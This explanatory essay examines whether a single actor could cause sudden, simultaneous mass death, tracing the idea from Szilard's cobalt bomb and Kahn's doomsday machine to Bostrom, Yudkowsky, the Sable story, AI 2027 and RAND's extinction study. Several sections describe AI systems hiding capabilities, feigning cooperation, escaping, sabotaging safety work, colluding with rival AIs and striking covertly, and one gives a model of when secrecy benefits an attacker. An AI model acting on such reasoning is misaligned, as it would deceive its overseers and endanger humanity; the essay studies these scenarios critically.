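# Sudden, simultaneous mass death or incapacity as a route to catastrophe

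## What is a sudden, simultaneous catastrophe?

A sudden catastrophe is mass death or incapacity that happens too fast for anyone to organise a response. The best-known description comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts, in *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI means transformative artificial intelligence), interprets this as a catastrophe that could come without warning and that nobody could stop. The idea is much older than the worry about AI. Physicists were debating a version of it in 1950, and much of the current vocabulary dates from 2002.

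A *simultaneous* catastrophe is the extreme case of a sudden one, harming nearly everyone at about the same moment. A *global catastrophe* kills or disables a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who may recover. *Extinction* is the death of every human. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become, so it can happen while billions are still alive.

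The last of these terms goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (how many people are affected) and intensity (how badly each is affected). A risk is "endurable" if people could recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples their prospects for good. Only risks that are both global and terminal are existential in his sense. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade, since humanity could eventually recover from either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this standard is needlessly high and puts mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. The objection has some force as a complaint about priorities, but separate words for disasters with and without survivors are useful when asking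 what a sudden attack could do.

*Loss of capacity* means that people survive at first but can no longer run essential systems such as power, water, food supply or government. Most deaths, if there are any, come later. A *single actor* is one state, group, person or AI system that acts on one plan. Many coordinated copies of the same AI system count as one actor.

### Speed, simultaneity and completeness

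The phrase "everyone dies in the same second" combines three properties, and people often present an argument for one as if it supported the others.

Speed is how long the harm takes, from seconds to decades. People can respond only in the time left after the first recognisable sign, so a process that takes years can still be sudden in effect if its early stages stay hidden. Conversely, an asteroid impact is quick, but Bostrom thought humanity would have a good chance of diverting an approaching asteroid with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb if astronomers detected it in time.

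Simultaneity depends on how much time passes between the first victims and the last. A weapon that killed people within seconds of contact could still take months to spread from region to region, which would give the later regions time to prepare.

Completeness is the share of humanity that the event kills or disables by the end. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that extinction needs its own argument, because populations are geographically dispersed, live in different circumstances and may adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who claims that an event would cause extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, and a large number of early deaths isn't enough to show that.

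Here is roughly where four familiar examples fall on these scales.

| Example | Speed | Simultaneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Minutes to hours near the impact; months or years elsewhere, through darkness and failed harvests | The region of impact first, then most of the world | Depends on the size of the body; extinction is possible |
| Nuclear war | Hours for the exchange of missiles; years for the famine that might follow | Target cities nearly together, other places much later | Survivors are likely, though nobody can be sure |
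| Pandemic | Months to years | In waves, from place to place | Historically a fraction of humanity |
| Slow loss of human control to AI | Years to decades | No single moment of harm | Possibly no deaths at all, but everyone loses influence |

None of the four scores high on all three scales, though the asteroid comes closest. Bostrom estimated that an asteroid would have to be more than one kilometre across, and probably between three and ten, to cause human extinction. He noted that researchers have linked the death of the dinosaurs to a body 10 to 15 kilometres across. But most of the deaths would come from the after-effects of the impact.

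Nuclear war is the sudden catastrophe that people most readily picture. The exchange itself would be sudden, but it would not kill everyone, and the case for extinction rests mainly on the slower effects that would follow. Bostrom appealed largely to uncertainty about these effects. He argued that scientists did not understand the climatic effects of a large nuclear war well, that future arsenals might exceed those of the Cold War, and that the survivors might face a collapse of civilisation from which they would not recover.

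A pandemic normally comes with warning because people fall ill in some places before others. Bostrom worried about an engineered disease that combined high mortality with long latency (the delay between infection and illness). Such a disease would still spread in waves, but unseen, so the warning would come late. Other means of attack can also turn a slow process into a sudden catastrophe by hiding its early stages.

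The fourth example is included because it has no moment of attack. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer realistically take them back. This would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, even if everyone stayed alive and prosperous. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk accumulative, as opposed to decisive. Rejecting either the sudden scenario or the gradual one does not rule out the other, so someone who finds Yudkowsky's image absurd may still expect an existential catastrophe from AI.

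### Szilard's dust

On 26 February 1950, a few weeks after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, four scientists discussed the weapon on an American radio programme. One of them, the physicist Leo Szilard, had helped persuade the US government to develop atomic energy. He wanted to know how much hydrogen fuel it would take to kill everybody on Earth.

*The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* by Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950), the transcript of the discussion, records Szilard's reasoning. A hydrogen bomb releases large numbers of neutrons. Most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, so a builder could surround the bomb with a suitable element. The explosion would throw the resulting radioactive substance, which in this example lasts about five years, into the air. Winds would carry it around the world, and over the following years it would settle everywhere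 as dust. Szilard estimated that about fifty tons of neutrons would be plenty, which would require about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen.

Szilard did not name the element on air, but he identified it as cobalt, the source of the name "cobalt bomb", in a footnote added when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the text. The footnote also gives the dose. If the dust lay uniformly over the Earth's surface, a person exposed to it would receive about 10,000 röntgens (a unit of radiation exposure) by the time the radioactivity had decayed. A tenth of that would kill if received all at once, but the body withstands more when the dose is spread over years, so the margin above a lethal dose was smaller than it first appears. Szilard allowed that much of the fuel might fail to burn, but even if 10,000 tons were needed, a country like the United States could accumulate it over ten years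 without appreciable strain. Supplies of the neutron-capturing element might be a tighter limit.

If the calculation held, this weapon would be complete but very slow on the three scales. Other physicists disputed the figures at once. According to Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*, they reacted with "astonishment or distaste" and pointed out that no one knew accurately how much continued radiation it takes to kill a person. Later that year, The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) summarised an exchange between Szilard and Arnold, another veteran of the atomic bomb project, who concluded that even a $40 billion cobalt bomb would leave some areas and some people relatively unharmed. Arnold's answer challenges the weakest part of the calculation, the assumption that the dust would settle in a uniform layer. If it fell unevenly, some people would survive even if the average dose were large enough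 to kill everyone.

Szilard asked, "Who would want to kill everybody on earth?" He answered that nobody had to want it, because a country that was losing a war could force the other side to stop by threatening to do it. Harrison Brown, the chemist who led the discussion, asked whether any nation would really carry out the threat. Szilard said he did not know, and asked who would take the risk of not believing it. Brown then remarked, and Szilard agreed, that it might ironically be easier to kill everyone in the world than to kill only some people, because nobody knew how to make the dust settle on one country and spare the rest.

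### Kahn's machine

Ten years later, in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a device whose only function was to destroy all human life, costing perhaps $10 billion. Its builders would protect it, perhaps by burying it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer that monitored hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set the device off. A magazine later reprinted part of this passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

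Kahn assumed that the device would kill people and did not explain how, because he was interested in what it would mean for deterrence. In theory the machine is an ideal deterrent, because no attacker could hope to survive. He then imagined that the United States would also publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine.

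Kahn rejected the machine as "not sufficiently controllable" because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and kill them too automatically. He did not think human control would make it acceptable, since no government would want to spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world. He also thought the superpowers would refrain because both were doing well enough in the world as it was. That last reason applies to states with much to lose, but not to an actor with little stake in the existing order.

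Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the doomsday machine famous. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the fictional machine has some similarities to a system that the Soviet Union actually set up. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, reported in a text published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kahn had thought a doomsday machine feasible within ten years. Ellsberg also claimed that the United States and Russia each have a real one, though of a different kind from Kahn's. He was referring to the existing arsenals and the plans for using them, so his claim is not evidence that anyone has built a device that kills everybody at once.

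### Bostrom's bangs

Szilard and Kahn each considered one weapon. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom tried to classify every way humanity's future could end, using four classes. Three of them involve "posthumanity", roughly a future in which technology has taken people or their successors far beyond present human limits. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never reach that stage. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value.

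The remaining class is the *bang*, in which intelligent life that originated on Earth goes extinct in a "relatively sudden disaster". It may be an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom listed eleven entries, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
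4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters, such as an accident with a particle accelerator
9. naturally occurring disease
10. an asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae and several other hazards because he thought them too unlikely to cause human extinction.

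"Sudden" has to be read loosely, because the list includes runaway warming, which nobody expects to happen in a day. The fastest item is a kind of physics disaster in which an experiment tips the vacuum of space into a state of lower energy and a bubble of destruction spreads outward at the speed of light, crossing the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second. It is the only physical process on the list that would literally match Yudkowsky's image, and Bostrom added that it seems impossible on the best current theories. Superintelligence appears as both a bang and a shriek, since a machine with faulty goals might kill everyone or might take over and pursue those goals. A bang, as Bostrom defines it, must thus be complete and relatively sudden, but it doesn't have to be simultaneous.

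### Two claims

In May 1950 the physicist Robert Bacher wrote in Engineering and Science's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that some of the warnings about the bomb clearly stated physical possibilities, but that the events were too improbable to warrant serious consideration at the moment. This distinction between the possible and the probable still divides the debate. David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained more broadly of a "new cult of doom" that spread only hopelessness. Szilard replied that he saw no use in scaring people either, but that if a house is on fire, one should not keep it secret for fear of frightening the occupants. His argument holds only if the danger is real, or if there is enough evidence of it to justify investigating.

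Whether something counts as a risk depends partly on what people can rule out. Bostrom's example was the first atomic test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counted it as a real risk because people have to act on the best estimate they have at the time.

Two claims need testing. The first is that a sudden catastrophe on this scale is possible, meaning that a single actor could use some known or foreseeable method to kill or disable most or all of humanity before anyone could respond. The second is that such an event deserves attention even if it is improbable. Bacher shows that a person can grant a physical possibility and still deny that it deserves attention. A person can also coherently accept the second claim while being unsure of the first.

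## Why would an attacker strike everyone at once?

Szilard's bomb and Kahn's machine were useful as threats, so their owners would have had to tell the world about them. An attacker who wants to win, and has no use for deterrence, should do the opposite. The argument for a surprise strike runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacker wants something that other people would resist if they knew about it.
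2. If they find out early enough they can respond, and the response may work. They might arrest the attacker, bomb its factories or, if it is an AI system, cut its power.
3. Every visible step short of victory therefore gives them a warning and some time to use it.
4. So the attacker does better to prepare in secret and to act openly only when no response can change the result.
5. A strike that reaches some opponents before others warns those it has not yet reached, so the safest strike reaches all of them together.

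Most of this is ordinary military reasoning, but the last step needs more care, because an attacker's "opponents" need not include everyone. Most people could do very little about such an attack on the day it happened. An attacker that disabled the governments, armed forces and technicians who could organise a response would already have most of the benefit of surprise. Coups work this way. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

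The argument therefore gives an attacker a reason to simultaneously strike everyone who could respond. The attacker would need a further motive to kill everybody, such as fear that the survivors will regroup or build a rival.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The condition that "no response can change the result" is demanding. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, calls it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in capability large enough for one actor to overcome all others together. Bostrom writes that the actor's advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor well ahead of its nearest rival does not meet this condition if the rest of the world could still win by combining.

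Bostrom thought that an AI project's chance of getting such a lead depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has started. If it takes decades, several projects can advance together, with none of them far enough ahead to dominate.

In his example for the cases in between, the whole climb takes a year, and one project starts six months before the next. After nine months, a project's AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Progress then speeds up, and the AI reaches strong superintelligence three months later. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the nine-month point, so a six-month head start becomes an enormous lead in capability.

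A six-month lead is within the range Bostrom found for six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important, including the fission bomb and human spaceflight. The second superpower followed the first after anything from one month to five years. The companies now developing AI, however, may be less than six months apart. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and its scenario has two strong rivals only one month behind the front-runner. With a one-month lead in Bostrom's example, the follower is two months into the final sprint when the leader finishes, which leaves the leader about a month to turn its advantage into victory. That might be long enough for a strike that takes hours, but most of the preparation would also have to fit into that month,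 or happen earlier with a weaker system.

A long lead does not guarantee conquest either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world with them. An advantage is decisive only if its owner can use it to defeat everyone else before they catch up, and it leads to an attack only if the owner is willing to launch one.

### Hidden preparation, then open action

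Bostrom described an AI takeover in four phases. First, human researchers build a system that can improve itself. Second, the system improves itself until it is far more capable than the researchers. Third, it prepares covertly, hiding its abilities from its programmers and pretending to be cooperative while it acquires money, computers and human helpers. Finally, it acts openly once it is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy.

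The AI might begin acting openly with what he called a "strike", which eliminates humanity and any automated systems that could offer intelligent opposition. It would have spread the weapon around the world during the covert phase, too thinly for anyone to detect, so that the effect would be "sudden and uniform". An attacker could therefore strike everyone at once even with a weapon that spreads slowly, because the spreading is over before anyone sees the first victim.

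Bostrom did not think the AI would have to strike at all. If it were sure that people could not interfere, it might ignore them and build over the Earth's surface within days or weeks, and people would die because they had lost their habitat. It might also take power through politics, financial markets or existing weapons, although he suspected these routes would be needlessly slow. He warned readers not to focus on the details, which he considered unknowable and gave only as illustrations.

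Large human conspiracies usually leak. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and the Soviet Union had spies inside it. Bostrom argued that an AI would find secrecy easier, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. But the AI starts out on hardware that belongs to someone else, and its developers can examine its internal workings, which police can't do with a conspirator's brain. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

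### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky compresses his version into one paragraph, the second item of a numbered list in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He does not set it out formally, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system needs only a modest channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, to acquire overpowering abilities that do not depend on human infrastructure.
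2. Nothing guarantees that this will happen slowly enough for people to react.
3. At least one physically possible means would then let the system kill everyone before they could respond.
4. A system that plans better than people do can find a means at least as good as any that a person can describe.
5. Therefore, losing a conflict with such a system would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

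The point about reaction time comes from the first item on his list. His example of a weapon is molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build objects atom by atom and could copy themselves. In his scenario, the AI gets the first machines made with the help of commercial laboratories and a person who doesn't know what the machines are for. The machines multiply, spread through the atmosphere, hide inside human bodies and attack on a timer.

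Yudkowsky's conclusion covers only what happens if people lose a conflict with such a system, though he argues elsewhere in the list that a conflict is likely. He compares losing to everyone dying in one second, but only in how deadly it would be. A ten-year war that left no survivors would be just as deadly, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the deaths being simultaneous, which comes only from the timer in his example.

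The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after a day or so of playing against itself. This is good evidence that human ability is not an upper limit. It is weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could acquire physical power, because a program can easily play millions of games of Go, whereas a new weapon has to work in a world whose rules its designer only partly knows.

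Yudkowsky makes a similar point later in the list, where he explains why it would be hard to use AI to stop other people's dangerous projects. He writes that nobody can risk a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at destroying the world's AI chips, "because people will notice". An attacker would face the same problem. Yudkowsky argues that humanity must make a dangerous AI safe on the "first critical try", since a bad enough failure leaves nobody to try again. An AI that planned to kill everyone at once would also have only one try, at something it had never done at full scale. It could test the parts separately or run simulations, so it might well be in a better position than humanity, but it would still be guessing how the whole plan would work.

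### Does the conclusion need nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology story a "lower-bound model", meaning that it sets a minimum. If a person can think of a workable plan, a much better planner can do at least as well, and will probably find something the person would never have thought of. Bostrom made the same point in 2014, writing that a concrete scenario can at best establish a lower bound on how fast and efficiently a superintelligence could act. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) likewise offers its scenarios as rough lower bounds and says that predicting the details is more or less hopeless.

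A plan sets a minimum only if it would work. Whether physics and chemistry allow machines like these is a separate question. If we assume for now that they don't, two lines of defence remain.

MIRI argues that an AI could replace humanity even if it could only match what already exists in nature. For example, it could secretly develop and spread deadly diseases and design organisms to take over human work. This argument avoids the dispute about nanotechnology, but diseases spread in waves, which weakens the case for a simultaneous strike unless the attacker can delay the illness until nearly everyone is infected.

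The other is to appeal to means that nobody has thought of. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prefer unforeseen strategies because they are harder to defend against. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for their 2025 book about superintelligence, that an AI could get around even a locked-down internet and secure DNA laboratories. Their reason is that any channel an AI can use to do good can also be used to do harm.

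*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how the race to build advanced AI might go, compares guessing the strategy of such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. You can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how, but only because the game starts from a roughly equal position in which a win is possible. A grandmaster with only a king cannot checkmate a beginner. Superior skill is a reason to expect that an attacker will find the best route available, but it doesn't show that any available route is both quick and complete. A channel through which an AI can do some harm may not let it harm everyone before they respond.

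Even without nanotechnology, the argument is still a good reason not to feel safe merely because every known route looks blocked. But the claim that nearly everyone could die at the same moment loses its main support, and an appeal to unknown means is much harder to test.

### When does secrecy pay?

The strategic argument rests on the assumption that hiding is safer than acting openly. A simple model shows when that is true. Suppose an attacker needs ten steps to win, and each step taken in the open has a 10% chance of provoking a response that stops the attack for good. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

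If the attacker hides the ten steps, cutting the risk of each to 5%, and then makes one open strike with a 10% risk, the chance of success rises to about 54%. But if hiding doesn't reduce the risk, the final strike is one more dangerous step, and the chance falls to about 31%. The table gives three more variations.

| Plan | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open steps at 10% each | 0.9¹⁰ | 35% |
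| Ten hidden steps at 5% each, then a strike at 10% | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.9 | 54% |
| Ten hidden steps at 10% each, then a strike at 10% | 0.9¹⁰ × 0.9 | 31% |
| Twenty hidden steps at 5% each, then a strike at 10% | 0.95²⁰ × 0.9 | 32% |
| Ten hidden steps at 5% each, then a strike at 50% | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.5 | 30% |
| Ten open steps at 1% each | 0.99¹⁰ | 90% |

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They are useful only for showing what the argument depends on. In general, secrecy pays when

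(1 − *h*)^*m* × (1 − *s*) > (1 − *v*)^*n*

where *h* is the risk of each hidden step, *m* the number of hidden steps, *s* the risk of the final strike, *v* the risk of each open step and *n* the number of open steps. With ten steps either way and a 10% risk for each open step and for the strike, secrecy pays as long as each hidden step carries a risk below about 9%. That is an easy condition to meet. With hidden steps at 5%, the strike itself can carry a risk of up to about 42% before the open plan becomes the better one.

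The condition is harder to meet if secrecy makes the work longer. A hidden project may have to work in small laboratories and buy supplies indirectly, while an open one could order what it needs. If this doubles the number of steps, the advantage disappears.

The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defenders can't see the preparations, and otherwise each hidden step carries a 10% risk of detection. The average risk per step is still 5%, but the attacker's chance of success is now about 61%, because an attacker who gets through the first few steps is probably one whom the defenders can't see. For the same reason, the defenders can infer less from a long period without incident than they might hope.

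The last row of the table suggests a different strategy. Acting openly is dangerous for the actor only if it alarms people. An actor whose open steps all look useful and lawful could do better than one who hides everything, and might never need to strike.

The model also leaves out time. Waiting may improve the strike, but it gives rivals time to appear and defenders time to discover the plan. Suppose each month of waiting carries a 5% risk that the attacker loses its opportunity. If another month would raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the attacker should wait, since 95% of 60% is 57%. If it would raise the chance only from 90% to 91%, the attacker should strike now, because waiting would reduce its overall chance to about 86%. A strong attacker with no rivals can therefore wait a long time, while one that fears a competitor may have to act before it is ready.

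### Four published scenarios

The best-known scenarios differ a great deal in how sudden they are.

| Scenario | Preparation | Kind of means | Time from first visible sign to the end | What must be assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | Secret, after rapid self-improvement | Advanced self-copying weapons placed around the world in advance | Almost none if there is a strike; days or weeks if people die from loss of habitat | One AI is far ahead of everyone, and nobody detects the weapons |
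| MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) | Secret, with unwitting human help | Molecular nanotechnology | Almost none | The machines are possible, can spread unseen and work on the first full-scale use |
| Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | About five months of hidden activity | An engineered disease, then growing dependence on AI and robots | More than two years | People blame the disease on a laboratory accident and turn to the attacker for help |
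| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | More than two years, mostly in the open, with only the intention hidden | Engineered diseases, then drones | Hours for most people, once the attack begins | People ignore an early warning and hand over industry and weapons, and the strongest AI systems join forces |

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI model that a fictional company, Galvanic, runs on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours. Sable escapes and sets itself up on a couple of thousand bought or stolen chips. Over the next five months it gathers money, human followers and influence over biological laboratories, and sabotages other AI companies to stop them from building a competitor.

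By then Sable could kill nearly all of humanity, but it holds back because it still needs people to run the mines and factories that supply its chips. It cannot safely leave people alone either, because some AI laboratories keep their computers off the internet, where Sable can't interfere with them, and one of those laboratories might build a rival. So Sable acts early, before it is certain of being in danger.

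A plague follows. The infection is so mild that many people barely notice it, and it has reached every country by the time anyone understands that it causes cancer. People blame a researcher at a virology institute, then organise an enormous response, using every AI chip they have so that a version of Sable can design individual treatments. After half a year, a tenth of the world's population is dead. The cancers later return, the AI again fails to save everyone, and robots take over the jobs of the dead. A year later, the narrator tells readers that they have cancer too.

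The fullest scenario that Yudkowsky has helped to write therefore does not involve a simultaneous strike. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a 40-minute video version, cites the pandemic's multiple waves as an example of the book's more complicated plot. People even have time to respond to the deaths. The attack succeeds because Sable hides who is responsible, so people make Sable stronger by working as hard as they can against the disease. In the model's terms, the attacker runs little risk when people notice a step, as long as they don't respond effectively. Earlier in the story, for example, intelligence agencies detect some of Sable's break-ins but blame foreign hackers.

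*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story was deliberately made an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. It says Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, taking the story straight to superintelligence, but readers would have found this less believable. That is a fair reason for a storyteller, and it means the slow plot is not a prediction. But Sable has to move slowly in the story because it depends on human labour and cannot yet safely make itself smarter, and a faster story would have to remove both limits.

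Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, thinks that even the slow version assumes too much. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, he objects to "parallel scaling", a new technique that makes Sable much more intelligent when it runs on more chips at once. He doesn't find the technique especially implausible, but he calls it an extra, unjustified assumption that moves the story from a world of many gradually improving AI systems towards one where a single system suddenly becomes dangerous. He says that if the authors think such a jump is likely, they should spend more time defending it, since this is where they differ from more moderate writers.

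*AI 2027* has no such jump. In September 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find signs that its AI system Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work and thinking about taking over. A whistleblower gives the researchers' memo about this to the press in October. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so in the scenario's "race" ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

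Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own interests. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it decides against it because people could probably still switch it off. It makes itself useful instead. Politicians rely on its advice, the armed forces adopt it and robot factories multiply. Agent-5 makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2029 both governments agree to replace their systems with a joint one, Consensus-1. The new system has no rival and loses little by waiting, since people trust it more with each uneventful week.

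In mid-2030, Consensus-1 triggers engineered diseases that it has secretly spread to almost everyone. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. The attack resembles the one in *AGI Ruin* but has a different purpose. Consensus-1 attacks because people are in the way of its factories, and surprise only makes an assured victory quicker. In the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, about two and a half years before the attack. By the time it comes, everyone knows that the AI systems could overpower humanity. Anyone who wanted to prevent this outcome would have to act during the open and apparently friendly years before it.

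In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the programmer Vitalik Buterin argues that death by engineered disease is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario makes it. He points out that the scenario's world has technology far beyond today's, and asks what would happen if the defenders had it too. In the model, better defences would raise the risk of each hidden step and of the final strike. The scenario avoids this by putting the strongest American and Chinese systems on the same side, and by having people hand their weapons and factories to those systems before the attack. If the defenders had capable AI systems that worked for them and not for the attacker, Consensus-1 would have much less reason to be confident.

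## Could weapons, disease or climate kill everyone quickly?

Buterin's doubt about engineered disease applies to every weapon that people already understand, because each might kill billions and still leave survivors. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025, tests this doubt.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team took three threats that people often call existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out what it would take for an AI to kill everyone with each.

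The team counted only complete extinction. They asked whether an AI could cause it if it tried, and did not consider whether any AI would want to. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a scenario that only might work does not disprove it.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes RAND's report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. The team could not determine whether disease was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. Of the three threats, the report called only deliberate heating of the climate "a true extinction threat", though the team found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

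RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control of the key physical systems, such as those that launch weapons or manufacture chemicals
3. the ability to win human help, by persuasion or deception, and to stay hidden for long enough
4. the ability to continue without humans

An AI would need the last of these because a collapsing society would stop supplying it with electricity and repairs before the AI had found all the survivors.

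The first, RAND's claim that extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it, is more debatable. It seems right for the three threats in the study, but Bostrom's AI would build over the Earth's surface without intending to kill anyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), describes a similar case, in which an AI alters the environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether people survive. The routes that RAND studied therefore require someone to intend extinction, but perhaps not every route does.

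### One survivor in 1.6 million

About 8.2 billion people are alive. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave 8.2 billion × 0.0001, or about 820,000, roughly the population of San Francisco. For fewer than 5,000 to survive, the disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million, a death rate of 99.99994%. The two rates differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the higher one would also kill more than 99% of the 820,000 people who would survive the lower one.

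A death rate for the whole population also hides two separate quantities. If *r* is the share of people who catch the disease and *f* is the share of those who die of it, then

survivors = 8.2 billion × (1 − *r* × *f*)

| Share who catch it | Share of those who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 82 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.6 million |
| 99% | 99.99% | 83 million |
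| 99% | 100% | 82 million |
| 99.99994% | 100% | About 5,000 |

If a disease never infects 1% of humanity, at least 82 million people will survive it, however deadly it is. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI might spread the pathogens quickly around the world. The team thought the main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would then have to reach them in some other way.

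An attacker could try to get around this by hiding the disease until it had spread, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*, so that nobody would know to close the harbour. Secrecy works against people who would isolate themselves in response to the news, but it does much less against people who are already isolated, such as the staff of polar stations, groups who avoid outsiders altogether and the crews of ships on long voyages. A large aircraft carrier can have about 5,000 people on board.

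Survivors' prospects also depend on how they survived. If one person in 10,000 happens to be immune to a disease, a town of 10,000 is left with one inhabitant, and a city of ten million with a thousand people who have to find each other among the dead. An island that the disease never reached still has its families, boats, tools and nurses. A few thousand islanders may have better prospects than a much larger number of scattered immune survivors.

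Past epidemics fall far short of these death rates. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. A 90% death rate worldwide today would still leave 820 million people alive. They know of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. For engineered diseases, they cite Millett and Snyder-Beattie's judgement that the likelihood is "extremely low" but not zero. AI might make such a disease easier to create, a fear listed in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), but the disease would need the same death rate whoever created it.

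### Would two methods do better than one?

RAND's report acknowledges that a capable attacker might use several methods together. A disease might then not need to be as deadly, if nuclear weapons struck the population centres that survived it.

People who escape one method of killing are likely to escape another. A remote island, for example, is both hard to infect and a poor target for a missile. Suppose each of two methods leaves 1% of people alive. If the same people survived both, 82 million would be left. If surviving one method had no bearing on surviving the other, 820,000 would be left. The real number would lie between these figures, probably well above the lower one. Even if chance alone decided who survived each method, a third would cut the number to about 8,200, and it would take a fourth to get below 5,000.

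The better argument for combining threats is RAND's warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out even if enough people had survived the attack to rebuild. This is a serious possibility, but extinction could take generations.

### How few people could recover?

Vermeer puts the smallest population that could eventually revive the species at "a few thousand people". He doesn't explain how he reached this number, but it is roughly what conservation biology would suggest. Biologists have long used a rule of thumb that a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run, and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long run. These numbers are for a population in which every member has an equal chance of leaving offspring. People vary a lot in how many children they have, and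 many are too old or too young to have any, so the equivalent of 500 such breeding members could easily be a few thousand living people.

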